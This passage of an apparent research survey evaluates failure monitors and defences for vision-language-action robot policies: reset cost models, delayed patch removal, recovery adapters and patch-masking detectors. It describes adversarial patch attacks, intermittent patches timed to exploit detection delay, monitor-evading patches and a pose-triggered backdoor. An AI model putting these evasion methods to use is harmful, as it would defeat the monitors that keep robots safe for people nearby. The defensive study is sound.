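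Even an ideal detector that catches every failure at step 0 could flag only 2.8% to 3.3% of successes and still be worth using. For π0.5 the limit was 2.0% to 2.4%. The limits are this low because failures are rare and running to the time limit is a small burden compared with a reset. The burden of a reset is an assumption, but the conclusion about this monitor did not depend on it. When a reset was assumed to be only twice as burdensome as a typical success, instead of ten times, the monitor still added 0.055 resets per task.

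### When half of all attempts fail

A 14% failure share is low for a robot under attack. DeepThinkVLA failed about half its episodes under PGD-10, so a 50% share is a more useful test of the formula. The baseline cost must change with p, because a fresh attempt is now also likely to fail.

At p = 0.5, p/(1 − p) is 1. If successes still last about 100 steps and failures 220, C is 0.103 + 1.227 = 1.33 resets. An ideal detector saves 0.227 resets per failure, and a false alarm adds 1 + 1.33 − 0.056 = 2.27. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.227/2.27, or about 10%. With its detection rate and timing unchanged, the lack-of-progress monitor would break even at only 3.5%, still less than half its actual false-alarm rate.

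As the failure share p approaches 1, the false-alarm limit for an ideal detector rises only towards 18.5% (0.227/1.227), because there are more failures to stop but losing a success also does more harm. RESCUE's weakest policy failed 87 of 150 episodes, which put the limit at 9.6% to 10.3%. The lack-of-progress monitor flagged 9.68% of successes in that test, about the ideal limit, but still added 0.26 resets per completed task. It missed some failures and caught others late, so it had less room for false alarms than an ideal detector.

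### If the attack is still there after the reset

The cost model draws each new attempt from the same mix of tasks and conditions, so a robot that has just failed has the same chance of success as any other. This assumption is reasonable after a dropped block or an unlucky grasp, but not when a patch stays on the tabletop or an attacker also alters the camera frames of the next attempt.

If the attack leaves the policy with a 5% chance of success, one retry raises the share of completed tasks to 9.75%. If the reset also removed the attack and clean success were 95%, one retry with the same detector would raise that share to about 95%.

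With unlimited retries, the robot would eventually complete the task. At 5% success, however, it would need 20 attempts on average, 19 of them failures, and C would rise to about 23 resets per task. An ideal detector would save the running time of those failures, equivalent to 4.3 resets, but the 19 resets would still be needed.

A monitor that resets the robot is therefore likely to help only if something makes the next attempt go differently. The attack may be brief, or the robot may restart from a position where the patch is out of view. A recovery script might also help by moving the camera or the arm, as it did for the systematic failures in LIBERO-Plus, but RESCUE did not test this with an attacker. Even after the attack ends, the robot may be in a state it can't recover from.

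### Good detection scores and no savings

The usual measures of a monitor would not have revealed these drawbacks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five measures of detection quality or timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitors watched for lack of progress, jerky movement, disagreement between repeated action samples, or signs of failure in the model's internal activations. They passed 61 of the 75 checks, though the checks overlap and so are not independent tests. But stopping and resetting at each alarm was not better than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations.

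Beating random alarms was too easy a standard. The monitors met it in 5 of 15 cases, but a version of the lack-of-progress monitor deliberately reversed to treat progress as the warning sign met it in all four of its tests.

Some of the high detection scores came from episode length. All 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit, while successful episodes ended as soon as the robot finished. Once the episodes were over, a program that only counted action chunks, with no information about the robot or the scene, could therefore separate the two perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 on every validation split and every held-out set. At step 50 the count is the same for both, so it cannot distinguish them.

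Many monitors are scored on their highest value in an episode, so longer episodes have more chances to produce a high value. The lack-of-progress monitor had an AUC of 0.979 on whole episodes but 0.637 when the comparison used only an early part of each task. A fixed time limit was also a better stopping rule than the monitor. Stopping every episode still running at step 168 added 0.004 resets per completed task, compared with 0.084 for the monitor.

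With the same alarms, using the script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. But on the two strong policies, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than doing nothing. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response had a threshold so high that no alarm went off in the test.

On the weakened policies, however, the monitor that read internal activations reduced the number of resets per completed task in three of six held-out evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043, on the policy that failed 34% of its episodes. Monitor-triggered resets can therefore help when failures are common and the detector is good enough, although the reductions here were small.

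### Repairs that cost less than a reset

RESCUE's resets are resource-intensive, and its recovery script is the same whatever has gone wrong. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a less intensive response on a mobile robot doing simulated kitchen tasks. The robot carries out actions in chunks of 50 steps. During each chunk, a separate model predicts what the cameras should show if the actions are working. A growing mismatch between the predictions and the camera images triggers an alarm, and the policy then rewrites the rest of the chunk.

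The disturbances were again accidental: pushes to the robot or an object, brief joint errors and objects that had moved. Success on the disturbed tasks rose from 28.6% without the monitor to 47.6% with it. To compare repairs fairly, Liu, Sun and colleagues restored 1,080 episodes to the moment of the first alarm and tried seven responses. The table shows four of them. The rescue and harm columns show the effect of one repair, while the last column shows results with further repairs allowed.

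| Response to the same alarm | Failing runs rescued | Successful runs broken | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait for the next chunk | 7.4% | 4.8% | 34.0% |
| Write a new chunk, ignoring actions already under way | 10.1% | 8.9% | 39.8% |
| Write a new chunk that fits the actions under way | 13.2% | 6.8% | 42.4% |
| Do the same, but keep more of the old plan after a mild alarm | 16.9% | 2.8% | 47.6% |

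With detection held fixed, the choice of response changed the success rate by almost 14 percentage points. Delay also reduced success. The best repair reached 55.8% when the new actions were ready at once, 47.6% after three control steps (0.3 seconds) and 31.4% after ten (one second). A one-second repair therefore did worse than ignoring the alarm until the next chunk.

*CheckVLA* defines an irreversibility time, the earliest point after which none of the tested repairs can restore success. Like the recoverability horizon, it depends on which responses the researchers tried. In a sample of 140 remaining failures, annotators attributed 31.4% to late or missing alarms and 23.6% to states that became physically unrecoverable before a repair could start. They attributed another 14.3% to errors in the policy's own actions that a correct alarm couldn't fix.

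These results are compatible with RESCUE's. More than 70% of the disturbed runs would have failed without the monitor, so it had few successful runs to spoil, and a rewrite takes a fraction of a second instead of a full restart. Liu, Sun and colleagues also counted completed tasks and did not subtract a penalty for each intervention. On undisturbed tasks, the repairs still caused 2.1% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail.

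A simple response can also work when failures are less common. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, trained a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal activations. When the network predicts failure, the arm retraces its recent movements and the policy tries again. On LIBERO-Long, this raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, a small VLA model, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. Runs with and without the monitor had the same step limit, which included the steps spent retracing.

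The gains were smaller on the easier suites, and SmolVLA lost 0.2 points on Object. Landeg and Tambe attribute this to the ratio of successes to failures. On Object, π0.5 had 124 successes for every failure, so breaking 1% of the successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. They also used alarm thresholds of at least 90% predicted failure probability.

### Interventions that break successful runs

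Predicting failures accurately does not always prevent them. The clearest evidence comes from software agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict when an agent would fail, and it reached an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%.

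Let R be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and D the share of successful runs that it breaks. If a share p of runs would fail without it, the change in success is p × R − (1 − p) × D. This is positive only when:

**p > D/(R + D)**

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household benchmark, R was about 12% and D about 56%. Intervening would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain. In the full test, adding a warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

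The harm on the question-answering tasks came almost entirely from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent knew the answer immediately, but repeated interventions kept it searching until it ran out of steps. For the agent that lost 26 points, the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

A better detector would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated what would happen if the monitor intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail, so that D is zero. Success would have risen by only 4 to 8 points, because the agents seldom recovered even when the alarm was right. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, although this is also idealised because it assumes the better result is always chosen. A robot can run a task twice only if its first attempt leaves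 nothing broken or out of place.

One remedy is to train the monitor to predict whether the response will help, instead of whether the run will fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs from saved points and tried three options at each: continue, hand over to an expert, or give up. Among the runs most likely to fail, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%, and the failure score could not be used to distinguish the two groups. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate didn't help, because it did not change how the runs were ranked.

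When only the monitor's prediction target was changed, from failure to the value of handing over, its average loss compared with the best option fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the expert, a monitor trained on the outcomes of each option handed over less often than one based on failure risk (35% of runs compared with 48%), and more tasks were completed (45% compared with 37%). This kind of training requires data on what would have happened under each response, which ordinary logs don't contain. RESCUE's branches contain that data for robots, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used them only to evaluate existing monitors.

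## Removing an adversarial patch after a delay

An adversarial patch makes the robot move wrongly, and removing the patch doesn't undo the movement. The arm may be on the wrong side of the table, and the policy has to finish the task from there in the time left. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how many tasks the robot still completes if the patch vanishes completely after a set number of action chunks. Their results give a practical upper limit for defences that keep the same policy and repair the image late. Masking or filling in the patch can at best give the policy the clean image, so repairing the image after k chunks should do no better on average than removing the patch after k chunks.

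Two earlier papers studied recovery after a disturbance ends. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked a joint of a simulated arm, released it some steps later and found that success fell the longer the joint had been locked. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests whether agents that plan with a learned model of the world recover from an attack that lasts only half an episode. Neither paper compares an optimised attack with ordinary errors of the same size and duration, so their results can't show whether the optimisation itself makes recovery harder.

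### The attack and the saved moments

Wu and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on 100 episodes each of LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal. The model outputs chunks of eight steps at 20 steps per second, so one chunk lasts 0.4 seconds and five chunks last two seconds.

The patch came from the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which was designed to need less access than UADA or UPA. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents the attack. The attacker needs the visual encoder's parameters, but not the language model's parameters or any knowledge of the robot. EDPA adjusts the patch to move the encoder's output for the patched image away from its output for the same scene without the patch, and to change how the patched image's output matches the words of the instruction.

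Wu and colleagues pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch, about 5% of the image, at a fixed place in both camera views. With the patch present throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal. They did not test a printed patch, which might have less effect because its apparent size and angle would change as the wrist camera moved.

The delay starts at the attack's onset, the first point at which the patch clearly changes the policy's actions. A change counts as clear if, at two chunk boundaries in a row, it is larger than 95% of the changes a random patch causes. The median onset was step 58 on Long and step 10, the first boundary measured, on Goal.

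A fair comparison also requires resuming an episode exactly where it stopped. LIBERO's standard snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the latest observation, and some variables that set the furniture's position and appearance. Without the gripper command, the first action after resuming could change by 0.148 on the model's normalised scale. Wu and colleagues saved the missing values and used a checkpoint only if a replay from it reproduced the original actions, final step and outcome. Their simulator and policy are deterministic, so each resumed episode has one fixed outcome, either success or failure.

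### Four comparisons

For each episode, Wu and colleagues also recorded the state the robot reaches under four other conditions by the same moment. They then removed any disturbance and gave the policy the same number of remaining steps. Each condition tests a different explanation for a low recovery rate:

- A clean run has no disturbance. If it failed too, the remaining time might simply be too short.
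- A random patch has the same size and position as the adversarial one but random pixels. It tests whether the patch does harm just by blocking the view.
- Random action errors replace the patch. At each chunk boundary, the researchers added an error as large as the one the adversarial patch caused, in a new random direction. This tests whether the size of the errors explains the harm.
- Fixed-direction errors have the same sizes but keep one random direction for the whole episode, so they add up instead of partly cancelling. This tests whether any steady push would do as much harm.

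The clean runs all succeeded. The table shows the share of episodes the robot completed after the disturbance ended.

| Chunks after onset | Long: adversarial patch | Long: fixed-direction errors | Long: random errors | Long: random patch | Goal: adversarial patch | Goal: fixed-direction errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
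| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 39.3% | 85.4% |

After two seconds on Long, the gap between the adversarial patch and the fixed-direction errors was 50.7 points, with a 95% interval of 37.7 to 62.3. The gap was positive on all ten Long tasks and on nine of the ten Goal tasks, and zero on the tenth. A blocked view, larger errors or a steady push therefore can't explain most of the harm.

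On Long, more than a fifth of the episodes were already lost at onset. By then the patch had been in view for a median of 58 steps and had probably moved the arm off course through changes too small or brief to count as an onset. On Goal, where onset usually came at the start, removing the patch immediately saved almost every episode.

The percentages include only episodes in which all the conditions have a valid state at the given boundary, which left 77 Long episodes at onset and 69 after five chunks. The eight missing episodes don't explain the fall in recovery. The robot recovered in 25 of the 69, and recovering in all eight others would have brought the total to only 33 of 77, or 43%. The recovery rates are probably somewhat higher than they would be over a full test, because the clean policy completed every episode in the comparison but only 91% of all Long episodes.

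Wu and colleagues repeated part of the test on the original OpenVLA, which produces its actions one number at a time instead of in chunks. On Long, recovery fell from 29.4% when the adversarial patch was removed at onset to 3.0% when it was removed two seconds later. With a random patch, recovery fell from 55.9% to 42.4%. This test had only 34 episodes at onset and 33 at two seconds. It also had no action-error conditions, so for this model it rules out only the blocked view as the explanation. The two models share the same backbone, so the second result is weaker evidence that other VLA models behave the same way.

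### Why the robot fails to recover

Every failed run ended because time ran out, and no objects left the workspace. More time might therefore have allowed some of these runs to succeed, as a fresh time allowance did for some failed runs in the RESCUE experiment.

On Long, the arm was in contact with the scene for an average of 8.9 steps under attack, compared with 3.9 under the random patch and 0.5 in clean runs. Collisions can't be the whole explanation, because contact was negligible on Goal and recovery fell just as far there. The attack's errors also pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next, with an average similarity on Long of 0.81 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.37 for the random patch. However, the fixed-direction errors were even more consistent and did much less harm.

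Wu and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. One possibility is that the comparisons match only the average size of the error across all the numbers in an action. An attack could do more damage with the same average by concentrating the error on the numbers that matter most, such as the gripper's height. Another possibility is that the patch's effect depends on what else is in the image, so its errors may keep cancelling the policy's corrections, which random errors would do only by chance.

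### What a late repair is still worth

A delayed repair can still raise success because so few episodes succeed if the patch stays. On Long, the success rate under continued attack, c, is about 9%. Perfect repair at onset would complete about 78% of the flagged tasks, a gain of roughly 69 percentage points, and perfect repair after five chunks would still gain about 27 points. On Goal, the same delay would shrink the gain from about 77 points to 19. These differences are approximate because the rates under continued attack cover all 100 episodes, while the recovery rates cover only the selected ones.

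Between the second and fifth chunks on Long, each further chunk of delay lowers success by almost 10 points. Waiting for several readings before raising an alarm therefore loses part of the gain. The wait can be long with a chunked policy, because a monitor that uses the model's internal activations gets only one new reading per chunk.

When the patch appeared three times per episode, the detector in *Detect and Suppress* recognised it in 81.8% of the readings taken while it was present and raised a false alarm in 0.39% of the others. As an example, suppose a monitor with these rates takes one reading per chunk, starting at onset, and a perfect repair follows each alarm. A Long episode that runs to 520 steps then has 65 readings.

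| Rule for raising an alarm | Average delay after onset | Tasks completed under attack | Full-length clean episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One positive reading | 0.2 chunks | about 76% | 22% |
| Two in a row | 1.7 chunks | about 65% | 0.1% |
| Three in a row | 3.5 chunks | about 50% | below 0.01% |

Waiting for a second reading removes nearly all the false alarms but lowers success under attack by about 11 points. Waiting for a third lowers it by about 15 more and removes almost no additional false alarms. The example combines a detector tested on π0.5 against UADA with recovery rates for OpenVLA-OFT under EDPA, and it treats readings as independent. Successive images look alike, so a detector that is wrong once is likely to be wrong again, and waiting would remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

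The theory of change detection sets a limit on this trade-off. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms, and let I be the average evidence of an attack in each reading (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between readings with and without the attack). As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains, when false alarms are rare no detector can have an average delay much below:

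**ln γ / I**

For the detector in the example, I is about 4.1, so limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 readings requires a delay of at least 1.7 readings. If an attacker made the patch harder to recognise and I fell to 1, the minimum would be 6.9 readings, or 2.8 seconds at one reading per chunk. A lower threshold could halve that delay, but γ would have to fall from 1,000 to its square root, about 32, causing two false alarms in every full-length clean episode. The harm from those alarms depends on what the repair does to a clean image.

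Attacks that cause larger errors are usually easier to detect. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a detector for replay attacks on robots, detected attacks sooner as their size increased to 5 centimetres, with false alarms held at about 0.5%. A patch that causes smaller errors might go undetected for longer, but it might also push the arm off course more slowly.

### Monitors that can act before onset

A monitor that looks for the patch itself doesn't have to wait for the robot's actions to change. The detector in *Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* makes a decision on every observation. If it recognised the patch in the first image, the repair would start before onset and could avoid the losses that had built up on Long by that point.

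Monitors that look for signs of a failing task usually react much later. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared five such monitors in simulation, and their average alarm times on failed runs ranged from 53% to 75% of the way through the episode. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, the best monitor caught only 11% of failures in the first quarter of the episode. For the median attack on Long, five chunks after onset is step 98 of a possible 520, less than a fifth of the way through. The study covered ordinary failures, which may begin later than an attack does, but a monitor that relies on the robot falling behind schedule is unlikely to react within two seconds.

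The repair also takes time. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that searches the image for a patch every 20 control steps and then chooses how to cover it. LIBERO runs at 20 steps per second, so if a patch appears just after a search, the policy can act on attacked images for another second before the next search starts. Each full search takes 5.9 seconds on average on a graphics card. A simulator can pause while the defence computes, but a physical robot would have to stand still or keep moving on attacked images. If it kept moving, the repair would come far too late for most of the episodes in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

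An attacker who can switch the patch on and off could also exploit the delay by removing the patch after two seconds, and the robot would still fail most of the Long tasks. The later images would contain nothing for a monitor to detect or for image repair to remove. In *Detect and Suppress*, a patch that appeared three times per episode lowered π0.5's success from 54.4% to 46.8%, and ten appearances lowered it to 26.0%. That experiment doesn't separate the errors made while the patch was visible from its later effects, but it shows that an intermittent attack can do serious harm.

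### Switching to a retrained policy

After the patch is removed, the original policy has to recover by itself. Wu and colleagues also tested leaving the patch in view and changing the policy instead. They trained a recovery adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour, and switched it on one or five chunks after onset. They fixed these times in advance rather than relying on a detector, so the test isolates the effect of delay.

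The training states came from one, two and five chunks after onset. A state was kept only if the original policy would succeed from it once the patch was gone but fail if the patch remained. This left 151 of 303 states on Long and 198 of 348 on Goal. The adapter receives the scene with the patch and learns to output the action that the original policy would choose without the patch. Clean demonstrations in the training data help preserve normal behaviour.

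The researchers compared the adapter with three other ways of training the same number of added weights for the same number of steps. The first used ordinary image changes, such as altered colours. The second, adversarial fine-tuning, pasted the training patches onto normal demonstrations. The third trained the adapter only on states from one chunk after onset. None of the test patches had been used in training.

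| Policy in use after the delay | Long, 1 chunk | Long, 5 chunks | Goal, 1 chunk | Goal, 5 chunks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original policy | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Trained on ordinary image changes | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Adapter, shortest delay only | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Full recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

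Both the adapter and fine-tuning on patched demonstrations greatly improve success at a delay of one chunk. On Long, each method had three training runs, each tested on 26 episodes, so the gap between 47.4% and 48.7% is one episode out of 78. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their adapter is better. In this test, training on the states that an attack produces had no clear advantage over training on normal states with a patch added.

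The delay affected success much more than the choice between these methods did. Waiting for five chunks instead of one lowered the adapter's success rate by 27 points on Long and 49 on Goal. The tests used only episodes in which the original policy could still recover if the patch disappeared, so success over all attacked episodes might be lower.

If the adversarially fine-tuned policy works almost as well as the original on clean images, there is little reason to wait for an alarm before using it. On Long, it succeeded in 90.0% of clean episodes, compared with 93.3% for the original policy, a difference too small to be reliable with 30 episodes per training run. Running the fine-tuned policy from the first step would remove the detection delay, but Wu and colleagues tested it under attack only at the two later switching times.

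## Detecting a patch and masking it out of the image

Wu and colleagues could remove the patch because they had put it there themselves. A real defence has to find the patch first, and if it masks anything else by mistake, the policy can't see that either. Even so, in *Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu raised OpenVLA's average success under eight attacks from about 1% to 62%, close to its clean success of 68%.

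Their defence targets patches that transfer between tasks. An attacker optimises such a patch on a public model, then uses it against models that others have fine-tuned from that model, on tasks the attacker has never seen. Wang, Li and Xu optimised their patches only on LIBERO-Spatial, but the patches also brought OpenVLA's success close to zero on the other three suites.

A patch like this can't rely on a particular mug or drawer, because the next task may not have one. The robot's own arm is in almost every image, and Wang, Li and Xu found that the attacks they examined distort how the model represents it. Some patches, including UADA, produce arm-like features where the patch is. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, weakens the features of the real arm. Sensors in the robot's joints measure the arm's actual position without using the camera, so a patch can't falsify that measurement.

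### Where the arm is and where the model places it

The defence first works out where the arm should appear in the image. It calculates the positions of the wrist, palm and gripper in space from the joint readings and the manufacturer's dimensions. It then uses the camera's position and lens settings, both measured beforehand, to locate each part in the image. The model's visual encoder divides the image into a grid of cells, and the defence marks the cells that should contain the arm.

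It then estimates where the model's own features place the arm. From 1,000 training images per suite, Wang, Li and Xu calculated the average features of arm cells and of background cells, and how much each group varies. While the robot runs, the defence compares every cell with both groups, using the square of the Mahalanobis distance (the measure that the DeepThinkVLA monitor applied to actions):

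robot-likeness = distance to background group − distance to arm group

A softmax function turns these values into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the cells that look most like the arm. The alarm score is:

**D = √(Σ w_k × d_k²)**

Here w_k is the weight on cell k, and d_k is the distance from that cell to the nearest cell where the arm should be. If 98% of the weight in a clean image lies on the expected cells and 2% lies one cell away, the score is √0.02, or about 0.14. If a patch eight cells away attracts 60% of the weight, the score is √(0.6 × 64), or about 6.2.

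The threshold is set using clean training images with patches of random noise pasted in, so that the defence flags fewer than 5% of these images. This keeps the defence from reacting to every odd object in view. Neither the threshold nor the two feature groups require examples of an attack.

### Masking until the two agree

After an alarm, the defence looks for the part of the image that caused the mismatch. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects D, averaging the gradient over 16 noisy copies of the image because a single gradient is erratic. The real arm also has a strong effect on D, so the defence leaves out the cells where the arm should be and ranks the rest.

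It then masks the highest-ranked cells one at a time, recalculating D after each. It stops when D falls below the threshold or it has masked a fixed maximum number of cells. It may have to mask many cells for a strong attack but only one or two for a false alarm.

In the encoder's attention layers, each cell updates its features using the other cells. The defence sets the weight on the masked cells to zero, so the other cells can't draw on the patch, and leaves the pixels unchanged. An attack such as VLA-Hijack uses one small patch to change features all over the image, and the masking should prevent much of that wider damage.

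### Success with and without the defence

Each entry in the table covers 100 episodes and gives success without the defence, then with it. UPA-RFAS is a transferable patch attack, separate from the UPA attack described earlier. In the "extra arm" attack, the image contains a second, ordinary-looking robot arm.

| Model and attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 0% → 64% | 0% → 73% | 1% → 70% | 7% → 42% |
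| OpenVLA, UPA-RFAS | 0% → 67% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 69% | 0% → 46% |
| OpenVLA, UADA | 0% → 69% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 68% | 0% → 45% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0% → 68% | 0% → 67% | 0% → 68% | 1% → 45% |
| OpenVLA, extra arm | 6% → 67% | 7% → 64% | 2% → 70% | 1% → 40% |
| OpenVLA, no attack | 78% → 79% | 73% → 73% | 68% → 65% | 53% → 55% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 12% → 84% | 25% → 97% | 40% → 94% | 8% → 82% |
| π0, UPA-RFAS | 53% → 92% | 97% → 98% | 85% → 92% | 70% → 84% |
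| π0, EDPA | 72% → 94% | 95% → 98% | 94% → 94% | 65% → 83% |
| π0, extra arm | 59% → 83% | 61% → 95% | 36% → 81% | 25% → 73% |
| π0, no attack | 95% → 94% | 95% → 94% | 93% → 94% | 85% → 85% |

The other three OpenVLA attacks gave similar results, with defended success between 47% and 71%.

The π0 results are a harder test than those for OpenVLA, where c is close to zero. EDPA transferred poorly to π0, which still completed 94% of Goal tasks, so nearly every alarm fell on an episode that would have succeeded. Halting would have made almost all of those episodes fail. With masking, success stayed at 94%.

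Wang, Li and Xu also tested the defence on a physical arm running OpenVLA, which had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch in view. With the defence, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attacked trials, and the alarm went off in all 20. P(alarm) is 1, c is 25% and r is 80%, a gain of 55 points. Twenty trials per condition give only a rough estimate, but the plausible ranges for the two rates under attack (about 11% to 47% without the defence, and 58% to 92% with it) don't overlap. The physical test didn't measure how the defence affects success when there is no patch.

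### False alarms that cost little

At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0. It also flagged 1.7% of clean images for OpenVLA and 0.9% for π0, and no more than 3% in any suite.

These false-alarm rates are per image, and false alarms can add up over a successful episode, which may involve about 100 images. At the 2.8% rate measured on Spatial, 94% of clean episodes would have at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. The steps aren't independent, but a large share of clean episodes probably still had one. Halting on false alarms lowered DeepThinkVLA's clean success by about 8 points, whereas OpenVLA's average clean success was 68% both with and without the masking defence.

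When a masking defence raises a false alarm, it removes a few cells from one image and evaluates the next image afresh, whereas a defence that halts on an alarm ends the episode.

With only 400 clean episodes per condition, the test was too small to rule out a 3-point drop in success. Even with a drop that large, the defence would raise OpenVLA's overall success once about 5% of episodes were under attack.

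Without any recalibration, the detector's AUC stayed above 0.9 for every attack when the lighting and background changed. Rotating the camera by 5 degrees, however, makes the expected position of the arm wrong, and the detector distinguished rotated views from normal ones with an AUC of about 0.95. Wang, Li and Xu present this as a useful extra, since a knocked camera is worth reporting. But masking is the wrong response to a rotated camera, because no part of the image is corrupted, and they didn't measure success in that situation.

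### Why masking can work where halting can't

Masking, unlike a halt, lets the policy retry the same step with an image close to the clean one. For r to approach clean success, the joint readings must be trustworthy, the attack must be confined to a small part of the image, and the rest of the image must show enough to do the task.

The joint readings help because, unlike DeepThinkVLA's plan, they don't come from the attacked image. They help most against the extra arm, which lacks the odd texture of an optimised patch. Five image-only detectors had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.78 against it on OpenVLA, while the check against the joint readings reached 0.97. Against optimised patches, the best of the five already had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99, so the joint readings added much less.

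Giving the policy the joint readings as an input does not provide the same protection. π0 receives them, and VLA-Hijack still cut its success on Spatial from 95% to 12%. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) notes that the literature is unclear about whether policies benefit from this input even when there is no attacker. A trained policy may give the readings little weight, whereas the defence compares them with the image using a fixed geometric rule.

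A second camera isn't necessarily a trusted channel either. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a single physical patch, 25 centimetres across, that appears in both the fixed camera's view and the wrist camera's. Joint readings can reveal that the camera image is wrong, but they contain no information about the mug or the drawer, so they can't replace the camera the way some drones replace a spoofed sensor.

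The check would fail if an attacker could forge the joint readings or the camera calibration. It can also fail when both are correct. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a slight change to the robot's starting pose. If the arm is in that pose, the image and the joint readings agree, and the scene contains no patch to mask. In their survey, Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that a robot's internal state needs as much protection as its cameras.

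Masking also requires the attack to be confined to part of the image. PGD-10 perturbs the whole image, so masking the attack would mean masking all of it. *CertVLA* (2026), which masks images in a way that supports a proof, likewise assumes the patch is small enough for one of its masks to cover.

The score gives no weight to anything inside the region where the arm should be, and the defence never masks that region, so a patch on the gripper might escape both detection and masking. Wang, Li and Xu moved their patches to 50 positions and found only a small drop in detection near the arm (the lowest AUC was 0.90), but the closest group in their results starts one cell away from the arm.

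Masking works only if the attack leaves the relevant objects visible in the rest of the image. If the patch is stuck on the mug, even a perfect detector doesn't help, because masking the patch hides the mug. An attack on how the model perceives objects might not raise an alarm. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a textured object that draws the robot towards itself instead of the true target. If the model still places its own arm correctly, D stays low. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge this gap, but argue that such attacks need more knowledge of the task and so transfer less well, which makes them rarer but not harmless.

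Wang, Li and Xu also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Patches built to keep the monitor's score low did less damage, and the hardest to detect did little more damage than a patch of random noise, so the monitor can help even when it raises no alarm. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one family of patches, on OpenVLA and LIBERO-Spatial.

### RECLAIM: choosing a repair without an alarm

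*RECLAIM*, by Zhu, Guo and colleagues, searches for image repairs at regular intervals, without needing an alarm to trigger the search. Each search compares several repairs with leaving the image alone. The chosen repair stays in place until the next search unless it becomes unsuitable, for instance because the arm has moved into the repaired area. The defence therefore doesn't alter every frame, but the searches run throughout every episode, whether or not there is an attack.

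The search starts from regions that hold the model's attention for a long time. A gripper or a mug may also hold attention, so the defence uses the joint readings and the camera geometry to discount attention on the arm. It then tries up to nine treatments on each remaining region, such as blurring it, covering it with grey or filling it in from its surroundings. A treatment qualifies only if it reduces attention to the region and a different kind of treatment leaves attention elsewhere much the same. Among the qualifying treatments, the defence favours those that give large reductions in attention and more confident predictions of the next action.

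*RECLAIM* raised OpenVLA's success under UADA from 0% to 52.9% over 240 episodes. PAD, an earlier method, reached 40.8% on the same episodes. It finds patches using image statistics and a separate segmentation model, then blacks them out. With the same settings, *RECLAIM* reached 53.8% under EDPA, 54.6% under UPA-RFAS and 38.3% under UPA.

The alarm-based defence of Wang, Li and Xu averaged 64% under UADA, on the same model and with nearly the same clean success. The two groups placed their patches differently, so the 11-point gap doesn't fairly show which method is better. The results without an attack are more informative. Zhu, Guo and colleagues tested two harmless patches of the same size, one plain grey and one with the UADA patch's pixels randomly shuffled.

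| Condition | All suites, no defence | All suites, *RECLAIM* | Long, no defence | Long, *RECLAIM* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Shuffled patch | 69.6% | 61.3% | 43.3% | 18.3% |
| Grey patch | 67.9% | 59.2% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| UADA patch | 0.0% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 38.3% |

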